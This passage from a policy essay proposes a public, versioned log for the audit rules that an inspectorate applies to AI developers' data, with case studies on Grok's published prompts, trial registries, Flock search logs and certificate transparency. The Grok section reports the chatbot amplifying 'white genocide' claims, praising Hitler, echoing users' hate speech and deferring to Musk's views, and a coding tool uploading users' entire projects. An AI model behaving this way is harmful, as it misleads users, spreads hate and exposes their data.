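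A more serious limit is that the inspectorate can prove only what it can state exactly. Scheffler and colleagues offer a proof that a particular lawful image is not on the hidden list. One general way to build such a proof is to sort the digests of the entries. The digest of an image that isn't on the list would fall between two neighbouring digests, and the list's owner proves that such a pair exists without showing it. The inspectorate could likewise prove that "asks how to organise a strike" is not an entry, but the proof would still be valid if the list contained "seeks advice on collective work stoppages". Images have this problem to a lesser degree, because a fingerprint refers to a particular picture.

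The inspectorate would also have to limit who may ask for such proofs. Each proof shows that a phrase is not on the list, and each refusal suggests that it is, so someone who could ask about ten thousand phrases would learn most of the list.

A sealed computer can sometimes replace the proof. The inspectorate could publish a small checking program, run it on the hidden list in a sealed environment, and record the attested answer that the list has 200 entries and that its digest matches the one in the log. This is simpler and can handle larger files, but it makes outsiders rely on the chip maker again.

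### Publishing totals

Totals show the scale of a rule's effects even when the rule itself is hidden. Companies already publish some totals for surveillance requests. Google reported 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. Frankle and colleagues describe such voluntary reports as among the only public data on surveillance requests. Judge Smith complained that neither Congress nor the public could assess the extent of the surveillance.

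The courts could add up their figures without revealing any single court's number. In the design by Frankle and colleagues, a judge who has issued seven orders splits the seven into twelve shares that look random but add up to seven, and sends each share to a different court of appeals. The twelve courts combine the shares to learn the national total, but even eleven of them together couldn't work out the judge's number. With 1,000 simulated judges, the calculation took less than 20 seconds once the shares had arrived. When 300 judges calculated the total directly with one another, it took nearly eight minutes. More complex calculations, such as counting the courts that issued more than ten orders for Google data, took tens of minutes in the largest tests, which is fast enough for a report once or twice a year.

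The inspectorate already knows its own figures, so it doesn't need this method to report them. It could publish how many entries are on the misuse list, how many it added and removed, and how many accounts matched in a year. The twelve developers could use shares to publish a joint total of flagged accounts without revealing which company had the most.

Totals must not appear too often or too exactly. Totals published just before and just after the strike entry would let readers work out the same count of twelve that the inspectorate could get by running Q3 twice. Frankle and colleagues similarly warn against releasing statistics so often that people can link them to particular investigations.

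Outsiders also cannot tell whether the numbers are true. Frankle and colleagues assume that courts report honestly, and they acknowledge that no technology can guarantee that a ledger matches events in the world. In their scheme, each party can usually see if another has logged something false, and has a reason to report it. But if investigators and a company colluded, they could log nothing at all, and a judge might discover this only when somebody tried to use the data as evidence.

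### A hidden list with one bad entry

The four methods give different results when the inspectorate adds entry 201, which covers advice about organising a strike, to its secret misuse list.

| Method | What outsiders would find out about entry 201 | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Later publication | The full text, on the publication date | That the harm can wait, and that the inspectorate keeps the salt and the date |
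| Selected reviewers | That the reviewers objected, if they may say so | The choice, competence and independence of the reviewers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Perhaps nothing, because the entry can satisfy every property that the inspectorate proves | That the proved properties are the ones that matter, and that the setup was honest |
| Published totals | That the list grew from 200 entries to 201 | That the figures are true |

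Only reviewers could tell what the entry is before the audit runs. The sealed computers could therefore require a reviewer's signature on every hidden file, as Google's designers suggested for their access policies, while readable files would need none. This would also give the inspectorate a reason to hide as little as possible, since every secret rule would have to wait for outside approval.

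## Telling a change of scope from a routine update

A reader of the log can get two versions of a rule and be sure that nobody has altered either since publication. The reader still has to work out whether the newer version changes the rule's scope, and the size of the edit is a poor guide.

### Versions 2 to 5

Suppose the inspectorate has now logged five versions of its rules.

| Version | What a comparison of files shows | Who could see that it matters | What would make it plain in the log |
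|---|---|---|---|
| 2: bug repair | Forty changed lines in the audit code and a shorter wording of Q3 | A programmer | A test run of both versions on the same sample data |
| 3: floor in Q3 falls from 1,000 to 50 | One changed number in a settings file | A statistician, or a developer with few flagged accounts | A named field for the minimum count |
| 4: interior ministry becomes a recipient | One new line in the recipient file and no change in the code | A lawyer who knows the ministry's powers | A separate entry for the new recipient, with a declared effect |
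| 5: misuse list grows from 200 entries to 2,000 | 1,800 new lines in the list and no change in the query file | Specialists in the subjects of the new entries | A field for the list's length, and a test run that counts matches by topic |

Version 2 changes the most code and makes the audit stricter. The old program counted an account twice if it matched two entries on the misuse list, so 600 accounts could produce a count of 1,200, which is above the floor for release. The repaired program counts 600 and releases nothing.

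In the same version, the programmers tidied Q3 by changing "a misuse list of 200 entries" to "the misuse list". The list can now grow tenfold with no change to the question, though nobody would have objected to the edit at the time. Under the old wording, version 5 would have made the question false, and the inspectorate would have had to change the query file too.

A reader who compares the files of versions 2 and 3 will see that 1000 has become 50. The number sits among time limits and memory settings, so she could mistake the change for routine tuning unless she knows that it sets the smallest count reported exactly. The change matters most for small developers. One that sells only to thirty pharmaceutical laboratories might have 60 flagged accounts. Until now the inspectorate learned only that the count was below 1,000. It would now learn the exact figure, and because the developer has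 so few customers, it could start guessing which laboratories were involved.

A programmer who reviews only the audit code would find nothing new in version 4, because the program's digest is unchanged. The inspectorate can fine a developer, but an interior ministry often controls the police and can open investigations into people. Version 3 makes version 4 worse by lowering the floor, so the ministry gets counts as small as 50 instead of only large totals.

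No single reader could judge version 5. Reading the 1,800 additions would take 60 hours at two minutes per entry, and a biologist who can assess the entries on viruses may not notice that another covers advice about organising a strike. If the inspectorate hides the list, outsiders see only a new digest and perhaps the number of entries.

### What a log entry could include

The inspectorate could attach a short summary of changes to each version. For version 3 it might look like this:

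```
version                      3 (replaces 2)
Q3 minimum count             1000 -> 50        WIDER
Q3 recipients                inspectorate      unchanged
misuse list, entries         200               unchanged
limit on repeated runs       none              unchanged
changes since version 1      Q3 minimum count 1000 -> 50
declared effect              Counts from 50 to 999 now leave the
                             sealed computer.
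sample data, version 2       no answer
sample data, version 3       180
```

Software can fill in the upper lines by comparing the files, so no official decides which changes to mention. It can also mark the direction of simple changes, since a lower floor or an extra recipient always widens the audit. The fields still need careful definitions. If the recipient field accepted "partner agencies", the inspectorate could add partners for years without changing the entry, so the field should accept only names from an official register.

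Software can't do the same for the audit code. Computer scientists have proved that no method can tell, for every pair of programs, whether the two always give the same answers, so readers also need the declared effect and the test run.

The declared effect, which an official signs, is useful only if someone could show it to be false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what such a claim needs: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for deciding. "Version 3 has no significant effect on privacy" specifies only the version. "From 1 March, under version 3, no count below 50 leaves any sealed computer, according to the developers' own records of what came out" specifies everything on the list, and one released count of 30 would disprove it.

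For the test run, the inspectorate publishes a set of invented accounts and runs the old and new versions on it. This would make versions 2, 3 and 5 easier to judge, but not version 4, which changes only where the answers are sent. The test also reveals only the differences that the sample triggers. An inspectorate that wrote its own sample could leave out anyone who talks about strikes, so outsiders should be able to add cases. A trade union might submit twenty invented conversations about industrial action and see whether version 5 counts them. If the list is secret, the test should report only totals, because a result for each conversation would let people work out what is on the list.

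### Mozilla's Anonym portal

Mozilla already owns a tool for comparing versions of code that runs in sealed computers. In 2024 it bought Anonym, which measures whether advertisements work by processing data from advertisers and ad networks in a sealed environment. Mozilla's *Building trust through transparency* describes the portal where these partners review Anonym's programs. They can download the source code and approve a program or withdraw their approval. The portal compares two versions line by line, marking additions and deletions, and shows release notes in plain language beside them. A separate job history lists the algorithm, data and program version for every run, so a partner can trace a result back to the code it approved.

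The post's own example leaves much to the reader's judgement. The release notes for version 2.21.0 of one program list a new file called seeded_random_generator.py, upgrades to outside software, converted timestamps, and an option to stop removing duplicate records. These may well be routine changes, but two of them could weaken privacy. In the inspectorate's audit, optional duplicate removal would let an official undo the repair in version 2 with one setting. A seeded generator produces the same "random" numbers whenever it starts from the same value, which is useful for tests. If a program drew its privacy noise from one, anybody who knew the starting value could subtract the noise. Nothing suggests that Anonym weakened its protection, and its partners could check the source code, provided they knew that these two items were worth checking.

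Only Anonym's partners can use the portal, not the people whose records it processes. The inspectorate could offer the same comparison to everyone. If it published its files as plain text, outsiders could also build a comparison tool themselves. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, did this with the instructions Anthropic publishes for its chatbot Claude. He had an AI coding tool split Anthropic's page into one file per model and add dates, so that ordinary software could display the changes between versions.

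### Changes that no single entry gives away

Some changes would escape all of this because no single entry looks alarming. The inspectorate could lower the floor in Q3 by a fifth in each version and describe every cut as a minor adjustment. At five versions a year, fourteen cuts would bring it from 1,000 to 44 in less than three years, and a reader who compared each version only with the one before would never see a large drop. The line for changes since version 1 is there to show the cumulative change.

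Two queries can also reveal together what neither reveals alone, through the same subtraction that exposed the twelve accounts in the strike example. If version 6 added Q4, which counts flagged users except those who registered with a university address, subtracting Q4 from Q3 would give the number of flagged university users, however small. A reviewer therefore has to check each new query against all the old ones. With three queries there are three pairs to check, but with twenty there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

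The inspectorate could also change what a word means. Suppose developers have flagged an account only after an employee looked at it, and the inspectorate then writes to them that an automatic match is enough. The number of flagged accounts might rise fivefold even though no file in the sealed computer has changed. The developers' staff would know about the change, but readers of the log would not, unless the inspectorate had to log its definitions and any guidance on applying them.

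Finally, an unchanged rule can do more harm when officials use it more often. None of the five versions limits repeated runs, so the inspectorate could run Q3 hourly instead of yearly without adding an entry to the log of rules.

### What outsiders found in Grok's prompts

The published rules for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provide a real history to test this against. On 14 May 2025 somebody at xAI changed Grok's hidden instructions, or prompts, without authorisation, and the chatbot started posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In response, xAI published the prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and their past versions. The company said the public would be able to review every prompt change, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

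Outsiders discovered few of Grok's problems by reading the repository first.

| Change or behaviour | How outsiders found it | What the published prompts contained |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Grok ignores sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | Users noticed the instruction | Not yet public |
| May 2025: posts about South Africa | Grok's posts | Not yet public |
| Early July 2025: permission to be "politically incorrect" | The published prompts | The new line, and later its removal |
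| 7 July 2025: old instructions return | Grok's posts | None of the history included the line that xAI quoted first |
| July 2025: Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions before answering | Users' tests | The attempted fix, afterwards |
| July 2026: a coding tool uploads users' whole projects | Network traffic | Nothing, because it wasn't a prompt |

In the February case, The Verge's *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’* reports that an employee had added the instruction and that xAI's head of engineering confirmed the instruction existed.

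The repository was most useful over one weekend in July 2025. xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and reporters found it there. Another new instruction told Grok to assume that media opinions were biased. By 8 July Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to TechYes, the repository showed that evening that the line on political incorrectness had been removed. Outsiders could read the wording of a suspicious change and date it to within a few days. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* cautioned that xAI might also have altered Grok privately.

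xAI's explanation a few days later made that caution look justified. It said that a software update late on 7 July had brought back a set of discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI blamed, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". When Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, checked that line against the published history, it wasn't there. He noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and advised it to publish each new prompt automatically. So on the night when it mattered most, the repository did not match what was running, and readers who trusted it would have blamed the wrong sentence, or at least only part of the cause.

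The other two lines that xAI blamed would have been hard to spot even in a perfect log. One told Grok to understand "the tone, context and language of the post", which sounds harmless. According to xAI, it led Grok to go along with whatever users had already said in the thread, including hate speech. xAI identified the lines only through experiments, by removing parts of the instructions and observing the result.

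Outsiders can run such experiments too if they have the old versions. The New York Times put 41 political questions from an opinion research centre to Grok, using the prompts xAI had published at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt and named the left under the July one. By 11 July, xAI's updates had pushed the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The experiment is close to the test run proposed for the inspectorate, and it measured an effect that readers of the prompts could only guess at. But it recreated only the published prompts, so it couldn't test xAI's account of the unpublished ones.

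Sometimes the prompt wasn't the cause. Users who tested Grok 4 in July 2025 found that it searched for Musk's views when they asked its opinion. xAI explained that the model, knowing that xAI had made it, looked for what the company or Musk had said. Willison (2025) linked to xAI's public remedy, a prompt change that told Grok to rely on its own analysis. In a comment in the prompt, quoted in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI said it was still working on a fix to the underlying model. Someone reading only the repository would have seen the remedy before learning of the problem.

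The repository also had gaps. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website had exposed the instructions for characters such as a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with publishing its prompts regularly, but its November list of the repository's contents included none of these instructions. Publication also did not guarantee quick scrutiny. The public safety rules forbade Grok to help anyone who clearly intended to create sexual images of children, but they also told it to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. xAI had last updated the rules two months before Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* drew attention to that instruction.

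Then the updates seem to have stopped. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a tracker page from the end of May 2026, dates the last change to six months earlier. Outsiders cannot tell a company that has changed nothing from one that has stopped publishing. The inspectorate's log would avoid this ambiguity if its entries expired, because each renewal would confirm that a rule was still in force.

In the July 2026 case, a researcher known as Cereblab watched the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's tool for programmers, and found it copying entire projects to xAI's storage. In one test, the tool sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and uploaded 5.1 gigabytes to storage. The uploads ended within hours of his publication because xAI's server began sending the tool two new settings, according to the Russian report *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026).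 The case involved no prompt, and the program on users' computers kept the same version number throughout. xAI could presumably have turned the uploads on in the same way, so a log of program versions would not have recorded either change.

### Switched outcomes in clinical trials

Medical researchers have to register a trial before it starts. The public entry is dated and lists the trial's *outcomes*, the measurements researchers will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. Registration is meant to stop them from measuring many things and reporting only the flattering ones. Readers can look up old versions of an entry, so they can see the rule fixed in advance and any changes to it, as they could with the inspectorate's log.

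Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested how well this works in *COMPare*. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each paper with the outcomes set before the trial began.

- The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes, the ones that matter most, and 55 per cent of the secondary ones.
- They added 365 new outcomes without saying so, on average 5.4 per trial.
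- In 58 of the 67 trials the discrepancies were serious enough, under the reporting standard the journals were listed as endorsing, to need a correction letter.

The team sent all 58 letters, and the journals published 23. Two of them, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, published none.

The editors who accepted all these papers could have checked the same registers. An editor at the *New England Journal* wrote that any interested reader could compare the documents. In practice, this took a trained researcher between one and seven hours per trial, after which a colleague checked the work and the team repeated the whole comparison with a senior academic. This care kept mistakes rare, and the team knows of only two among the 756 discrepancies it reported. Few readers will spend an afternoon on one paper, and the inspectorate shouldn't expect many to spend that long on each version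 of its rules.

Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change, whether or not the change was a good idea, because there are often valid reasons for one. Only 14 per cent of the new outcomes came with such a disclosure. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that planning in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". The team didn't disagree, since the standard allows changes that the paper discloses, and they had added and disclosed two outcomes in their own study. The inspectorate's declared effect could work the same way. A reader who finds an undeclared widening has grounds for complaint even if she can't say whether the widening was justified.

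The dispute also shows that a term can change meaning between the rule and the result. One trial of a hepatitis C drug had planned to report the amount of virus in the blood at week 4 after treatment. The *New England Journal* insisted that the paper had done so, but the table it cited gave figures for week 4 of a twelve-week treatment. A program that searched both texts for "week 4" would have found a match. In another trial, the team found three different lists of outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol, so nobody could tell which list the researchers had switched from. The inspectorate needs a single official version, and its sealed computers should reject any other.

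### Search logs of police cameras

Flock Safety, an American company, supplies cameras that record the licence plates of passing cars in more than 5,000 communities. Officers can often search other towns' cameras and must give a reason for each search, which Flock logs. This log of uses records who searched and when, whereas the inspectorate's log of rules records what the audit permits.

404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* used the search log of a single police department, in Danville, Illinois, which researchers had obtained through a public records request. Officers across the country had searched Danville's cameras, so the log included their searches too. It contained more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, had no formal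 contract with Flock, the company that runs the camera network. Officers had typed reasons such as "ICE WARRANT" and "illegal immigration", and every search with "immigration" as its reason came after President Trump's inauguration. The officers were using Flock's ordinary search tool, so they were making heavier use of an existing power, and a log of rules would probably not have shown the change.

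According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), Berkeley police discovered in July 2025 that outside agencies had searched the department's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (the border agency). A month later, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving CBP access to Illinois data. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* reports that the company stopped outside agencies from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia.

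The log worked because officers wrote down their real reasons. *Flock Safety's Feature Updates Cannot Make Automated License Plate Readers Safe* (2025), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that "investigation" can mean virtually anything and that an officer can reuse a genuine case number for an unrelated search. Flock made case codes compulsory in August 2026, except in emergencies. The Record cites a Washington Post count of at least 50 officers charged with misusing the system, so the risk of false reasons is real.

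Access to Flock's search logs shrank in several steps. In October 2025, Thomas (2025) called transparency "the living record that shows every search" in *Policy Pulse*, a post on Flock's blog. Under the same post, as quoted in van Pelt's (2025) *The Burden of Compliance Shouldn't Stand in the Way of Public Safety*, police agencies could remove the search reason and case number from their public exports. Van Pelt runs HaveIBeenFlocked, a campaign site that collects the logs. On 11 December, according to a police reply quoted in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, Flock removed officers' names, licence plates and vehicle descriptions from the logs that agencies receive about searches across the network. According to a company email in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, Flock also removed the free-text reason.

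Flock said it was protecting officers and active investigations, and it had a reasonable argument because some police departments had released logs without redacting the license plates. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that van Pelt's site held more than 2.3 million plates, along with tens of millions of searches. A reader could connect a particular car with the reason for a search, such as "drug trafficking" or "homicide". An EFF lawyer told 404 Media that the EFF had the same data but chose not to publish it because it does not release data about victims of surveillance. But Flock could have removed the plates and left the reasons.

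Flock Safety says in Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* that since December 2025 officers have had to choose an offence type from a standard list instead of typing free text, which "creates clarity in audit reports". This kind of machine-readable field would help readers of the inspectorate's log, but it has a drawback here. Software can easily count the offence types, but an officer can no longer reveal the purpose of a search by typing "ICE WARRANT" in that field. The inspectorate should keep the free text alongside its fields, with personal details removed. Records that a journalist obtained from Ball State University still show immigration-related searches in January 2026, according to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. In August 2026 Flock's chief executive said that cities could now block outside searches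 tied to immigration, according to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026).

Flock also keeps a record closer to a log of rules, though the public sees less of it. HaveIBeenFlocked's *How to Request Audit Logs* explains that a separate event log, which some agencies can export, lists changes to the system, such as a new sharing link between two agencies. The settings, including who may search the cameras and how long the data stays, aren't available as a file. Reporters could count the immigration lookups from the search log alone, but they couldn't see when each city had opened its cameras to outsiders. If they had seen only the settings, they would have known that Danville shared its data but not what for.

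Zhao makes the same distinction for AI agents, where a configuration can show what a system could do but only a record of its runs shows what it did. The inspectorate therefore needs its separate list of runs as much as its log of rules, and each run record should note the rule version, as in Anonym's job history. These records would also be safer to publish than Flock's, because they can leave out individuals. The date, developer, question, rule version and recipient for each run would be enough to show that Q3 had begun to run every hour.

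The list of fields in those run records is also a rule, and the inspectorate should log it with the others. When Flock removed the fields in December 2025, outsiders worked out the change from the company's emails to its customers and an officer's reply to a records request. In the inspectorate's log, removing a field would create a dated, signed entry, and software could mark it as a reduction in what outsiders can see.

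## Who watches the log and what they can do

A log entry that marks a change as wider helps only if somebody reads it, has a reason to object and can act on it. Web certificates provide the longest record of how often that happens, because outsiders have searched certificate logs for more than ten years.

### Symantec loses the browsers' trust

In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the public logs. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it without a request from Google. Symantec said its staff had made the certificate for an internal test. It dismissed the employees involved and reported 23 such certificates. Google's engineers searched the logs again and soon found more. Symantec then reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

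Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring company SSLMate, found more unauthorised certificates in the logs. The investigation spread to companies that issued certificates on Symantec's behalf, and Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise the issuing of at least 30,000. Symantec said this figure was exaggerated and admitted to 127. Later that year it sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Chrome and Firefox withdrew trust from Symantec's old certificates in stages during 2018.

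Google was unusually well placed to act because it owned the name on the first certificate, employed people who read the logs, and made a browser that could reject Symantec's certificates. Even so, the full penalty took three years, partly because many websites had to replace their certificates before browsers could stop accepting the old ones.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare was slower to notice certificates issued for 1.1.1.1, the address of its public service that translates website names into numeric addresses. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve such certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Someone who had a matching private key and could intercept traffic could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina.

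Fina revoked five of the twelve within 33 minutes. The others lasted between 9 and 103 days. Fina revoked three of them within five minutes of one another on 6 November 2024, so somebody there had probably noticed a problem. But it issued six more the following year.

The certificates were in public logs all this time, but the first public alarm in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for reporting security flaws, and its staff misjudged both. On 3 September Zhang (2025) told a Mozilla mailing list in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare's engineers saw a mailing-list report that morning and wrote to Fina and Microsoft. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours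 later, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

Cloudflare runs certificate logs and offers its customers alerts about certificates issued in their names. It gives three reasons for missing these certificates. Its alert system ignored certificates for numeric addresses. It hadn't built good enough filters for its own alerts, and its names generate too many certificates for staff to check by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its domains.

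Fina said it had made the certificates to test its systems and had entered the wrong addresses. It also said the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse but could not verify Fina's account.

Cloudflare called the detection lucky. Browsers often require proof that a certificate is in a log, but most programs that connect securely to 1.1.1.1 don't, so they would have accepted Fina's certificates even without a log entry. The inspectorate's sealed computers avoid this weakness if they reject every unlogged version.

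The penalty also depended on who already trusted Fina. Microsoft did by default, while Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android did not. Browser makers still use the heavier penalty. Cloudflare reported that Chrome and Mozilla would stop trusting certificates that Entrust, another authority, issued after November 2024, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards.

### Do monitoring services see everything?

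Most website owners cannot read the certificate logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, calculated that an owner would have to download at least 28 gigabytes a day. The researchers tested five services that search the logs for other people. No complete list of any site's certificates exists, so they pooled the results of all five services and measured each one against the pool. The results in October 2018 for the 1,000 most popular websites, 982 of which had certificates in the logs, were as follows.

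| Service | Share of certificates missed | Sites with incomplete results |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 |

The services did much better on less popular sites, where Censys missed at most 1 per cent. Li and colleagues traced some of the gaps to particular faults. crt.sh had left some entries unprocessed for more than a year, and Censys had lost several days' worth of entries, which it attributed to a data migration.

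Kimura (*Reliability of Monitors*, 2023) asked on a public forum whether anyone had a remedy. Ayer, whose company SSLMate comes fourth in the table, replied that the study was wrong about his service. He said the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results. He also said they had counted certificates that no browser would accept, and preliminary versions that SSLMate deliberately omits when it returns the final certificate. According to Ayer, they could not name a single valid certificate that his service lacked.

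Ayer has a commercial interest, but his objections are specific. If the researchers sometimes counted a preliminary and a final version as two certificates, as he says, they also overstated how many certificates the other services missed. His objections don't explain the results of one small experiment. Li and colleagues requested 102 certificates for their own domains, so they knew exactly what the services should find. Four services found them all within eight hours, while Facebook's still lacked 21 of them weeks later. Researchers have since compared six services automatically for 52 days and found 14 likely faults in how they work.

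The inspectorate's log is short enough for any reader to download, so nobody needs a service to search it. But few people can judge the entries.

### Who would read the audit rules

Certificates are easy to check because the owner of a domain name can have a program compare the log with its own list of certificates. Nobody has such a list for audit rules. The inspectorate decides which rules it wants, and version 4, which sends answers to the interior ministry, is what it ordered. Whether sending them there is acceptable depends on law and politics.

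Several groups could take on part of the owner's role.

| Possible reader | What it would probably notice | What it might let pass | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Questions that expose its trade secrets | Changes that hurt only its users | Refuse to send the data |
| A civil liberties group | New recipients, or list entries about strikes and protests | Small technical changes | Publicise the change or go to court |
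| A rival state under a treaty | Questions that touch its own military | Surveillance that both governments like | Suspend its cooperation |
| A person in the data | Changes that affect people like them | Almost everything, because they don't know they are in the data | Complain or join a court case |

Developers are the strongest readers because they can refuse and can afford lawyers and programmers. Rival states have money, experts and a strong motive, but they would take part only in an international audit, and might object to harmless changes to gain time or concessions. People whose information is in the data have the most to lose and would depend on others to alert them.

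Civil liberties groups come closest to representing those people. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* announced in March 2025 that the organization, Liberty and two other claimants were suing the British government over secret orders to technology companies. But a group with a few lawyers can't be expected to check every change to a settings file.

Someone therefore has to pay reviewers to read each version. In the forum thread that Kimura started, Matt Palmer argued that customers who want a complete monitoring service need a contract for one, and that customers whose contract promises nothing have no grounds for complaint. By the same logic, the inspectorate's critics can't count on volunteers to read every version. If three specialists each spent two weeks on a version and there were five versions a year, they would need 30 person-weeks, about two-thirds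 of a full-time job. A small levy on the developers could cover this. Neither the inspectorate nor the developers should choose the reviewers, since both would prefer lenient ones on some subjects.

The contract should require the reviewers to publish a written opinion in the log on every version, even when they have no objection. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers approved a version or never reviewed it.

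Li and colleagues propose that certificate authorities regularly issue test certificates so that anyone can see whether the monitoring services report them. The inspectorate's funders could test the log's reviewers in a similar way by occasionally logging a version that widens the audit but that the sealed computers are built to reject. To keep the test secret, they would publish a salted digest of a note explaining it, then reveal the note and salt afterwards. Reviewers who missed a floor of 5 in a test would probably miss it in a real version too.

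### What happens after an alarm

The inspectorate needs a fixed procedure, because readers who find something wrong would otherwise have to persuade the same officials who made the change.

1. The inspectorate logs the new version with its declared effect, and the sealed computers keep running the old version.
2. Monitors compare the two. Any developer or registered group can file an objection as a log entry, so the inspectorate can't lose it.
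3. An independent reviewer reads the version and the objections, then either signs the version or refuses and gives reasons.
4. The sealed computers accept the version only when the waiting period has passed and the reviewer has signed.
5. Each developer's software makes the same two checks before it sends any data. The law protects a developer that refuses a version that fails them.
6. If a fault comes to light later, the reviewer or the inspectorate logs a withdrawal, and the sealed computers return to an earlier version that is no wider.

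Step 6 can't recover answers that have already been released. If the ministry has read a Q3 count of 60 for a developer with thirty customers, it still knows that number after the return to version 2. Protecting people therefore depends on the delay in step 4, so the inspectorate shouldn't be able to shorten it.

A developer that dislikes audits could object to every version, so an objection should require the reviewer to respond but should not by itself delay the new version. If the reviewer refuses to sign, the old version stays in force until the inspectorate persuades a court, so a slow court delays the inspectorate rather than exposing the people in the data.

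Somebody with control of a sealed computer could set its clock forward by a month, so the computer also needs a reliable way to check the date, which the witnesses' dated signatures can provide. Before accepting version 4, it would require a checkpoint that contains that version and has enough witness signatures dated at least 30 days ago. It would also require a second checkpoint, consistent with the first, that the witnesses have signed within the past day. The inspectorate could skip the delay only if enough dishonest witnesses supplied all the required signatures with false dates.

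### A 30-day delay and an emergency

Suppose the inspectorate logs version 4 on 1 March with a 30-day delay, and the reviewers need 14 days. Whether they finish before the delay ends depends on how often somebody checks the log.

| Arrangement | Latest date somebody sees version 4 | Review ends | Version 4 takes effect | Time left to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily check | 2 March | 16 March | 31 March | 15 days |
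| Weekly check | 8 March | 22 March | 31 March | 9 days |
| Check every 30 days | 31 March | 14 April | 31 March | None: the review ends 14 days late |
| Daily check, emergency exception | 2 March | 16 March | 1 March | None: the review ends 15 days late |

The delay has to cover the interval between checks, the review, and some time for a decision. The Fina case suggests that estimates of the interval between checks can be unreliable. Cloudflare could have checked the logs every day but took more than 18 months to notice the problem, while Microsoft responded in nine hours.

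Two weeks would be ample for version 4, which adds one recipient. Version 5 would take 60 hours to read, which is two weeks of work for one specialist reading six hours a day. The reviewers should be able to extend the period once for a version that size.

Inspectorates will want an exception for emergencies, and the last row of the table shows why this is dangerous. If an emergency rule took effect immediately and repeated runs were not limited, the inspectorate could send the ministry 360 hourly counts before the review ended. A short expiry date doesn't fix the problem. If an emergency version lasted ten days, it would lapse on 11 March, and the reviewers would spend another five days assessing a rule no longer in force. The inspectorate could declare a new emergency on 12 March. Even a one-hour exception would allow one run of Q3. Outsiders would see all of this in the log, but only after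 the answers had gone out.

Many emergencies don't need a general exception. If a bug leaks private data, the inspectorate should be able to withdraw a version or raise a floor at once, because this only narrows the audit. If the inspectorate fears that a developer will delete records, the sealed computer could run the new question immediately and encrypt the answer so that nobody can read it until the reviewer approves the question and hands over the key.

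The inspectorate may sometimes need a new answer the same day, for example because it believes a user is about to release a virus. A reviewer on call could approve a single run within hours, and the log would immediately show the question and the approval. The protection would then depend on one person who had little time and heard mostly the inspectorate's side. If such approvals rose from one a year to one a month, readers of the log could at least raise the increase in parliament.

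### When a state orders a secret change

A government can also order a company to change its system and forbid it to tell anyone. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Office can issue a *technical capability notice*, which compels a company to change its services so that the authorities can use their powers to obtain data (Liberty, 2026).

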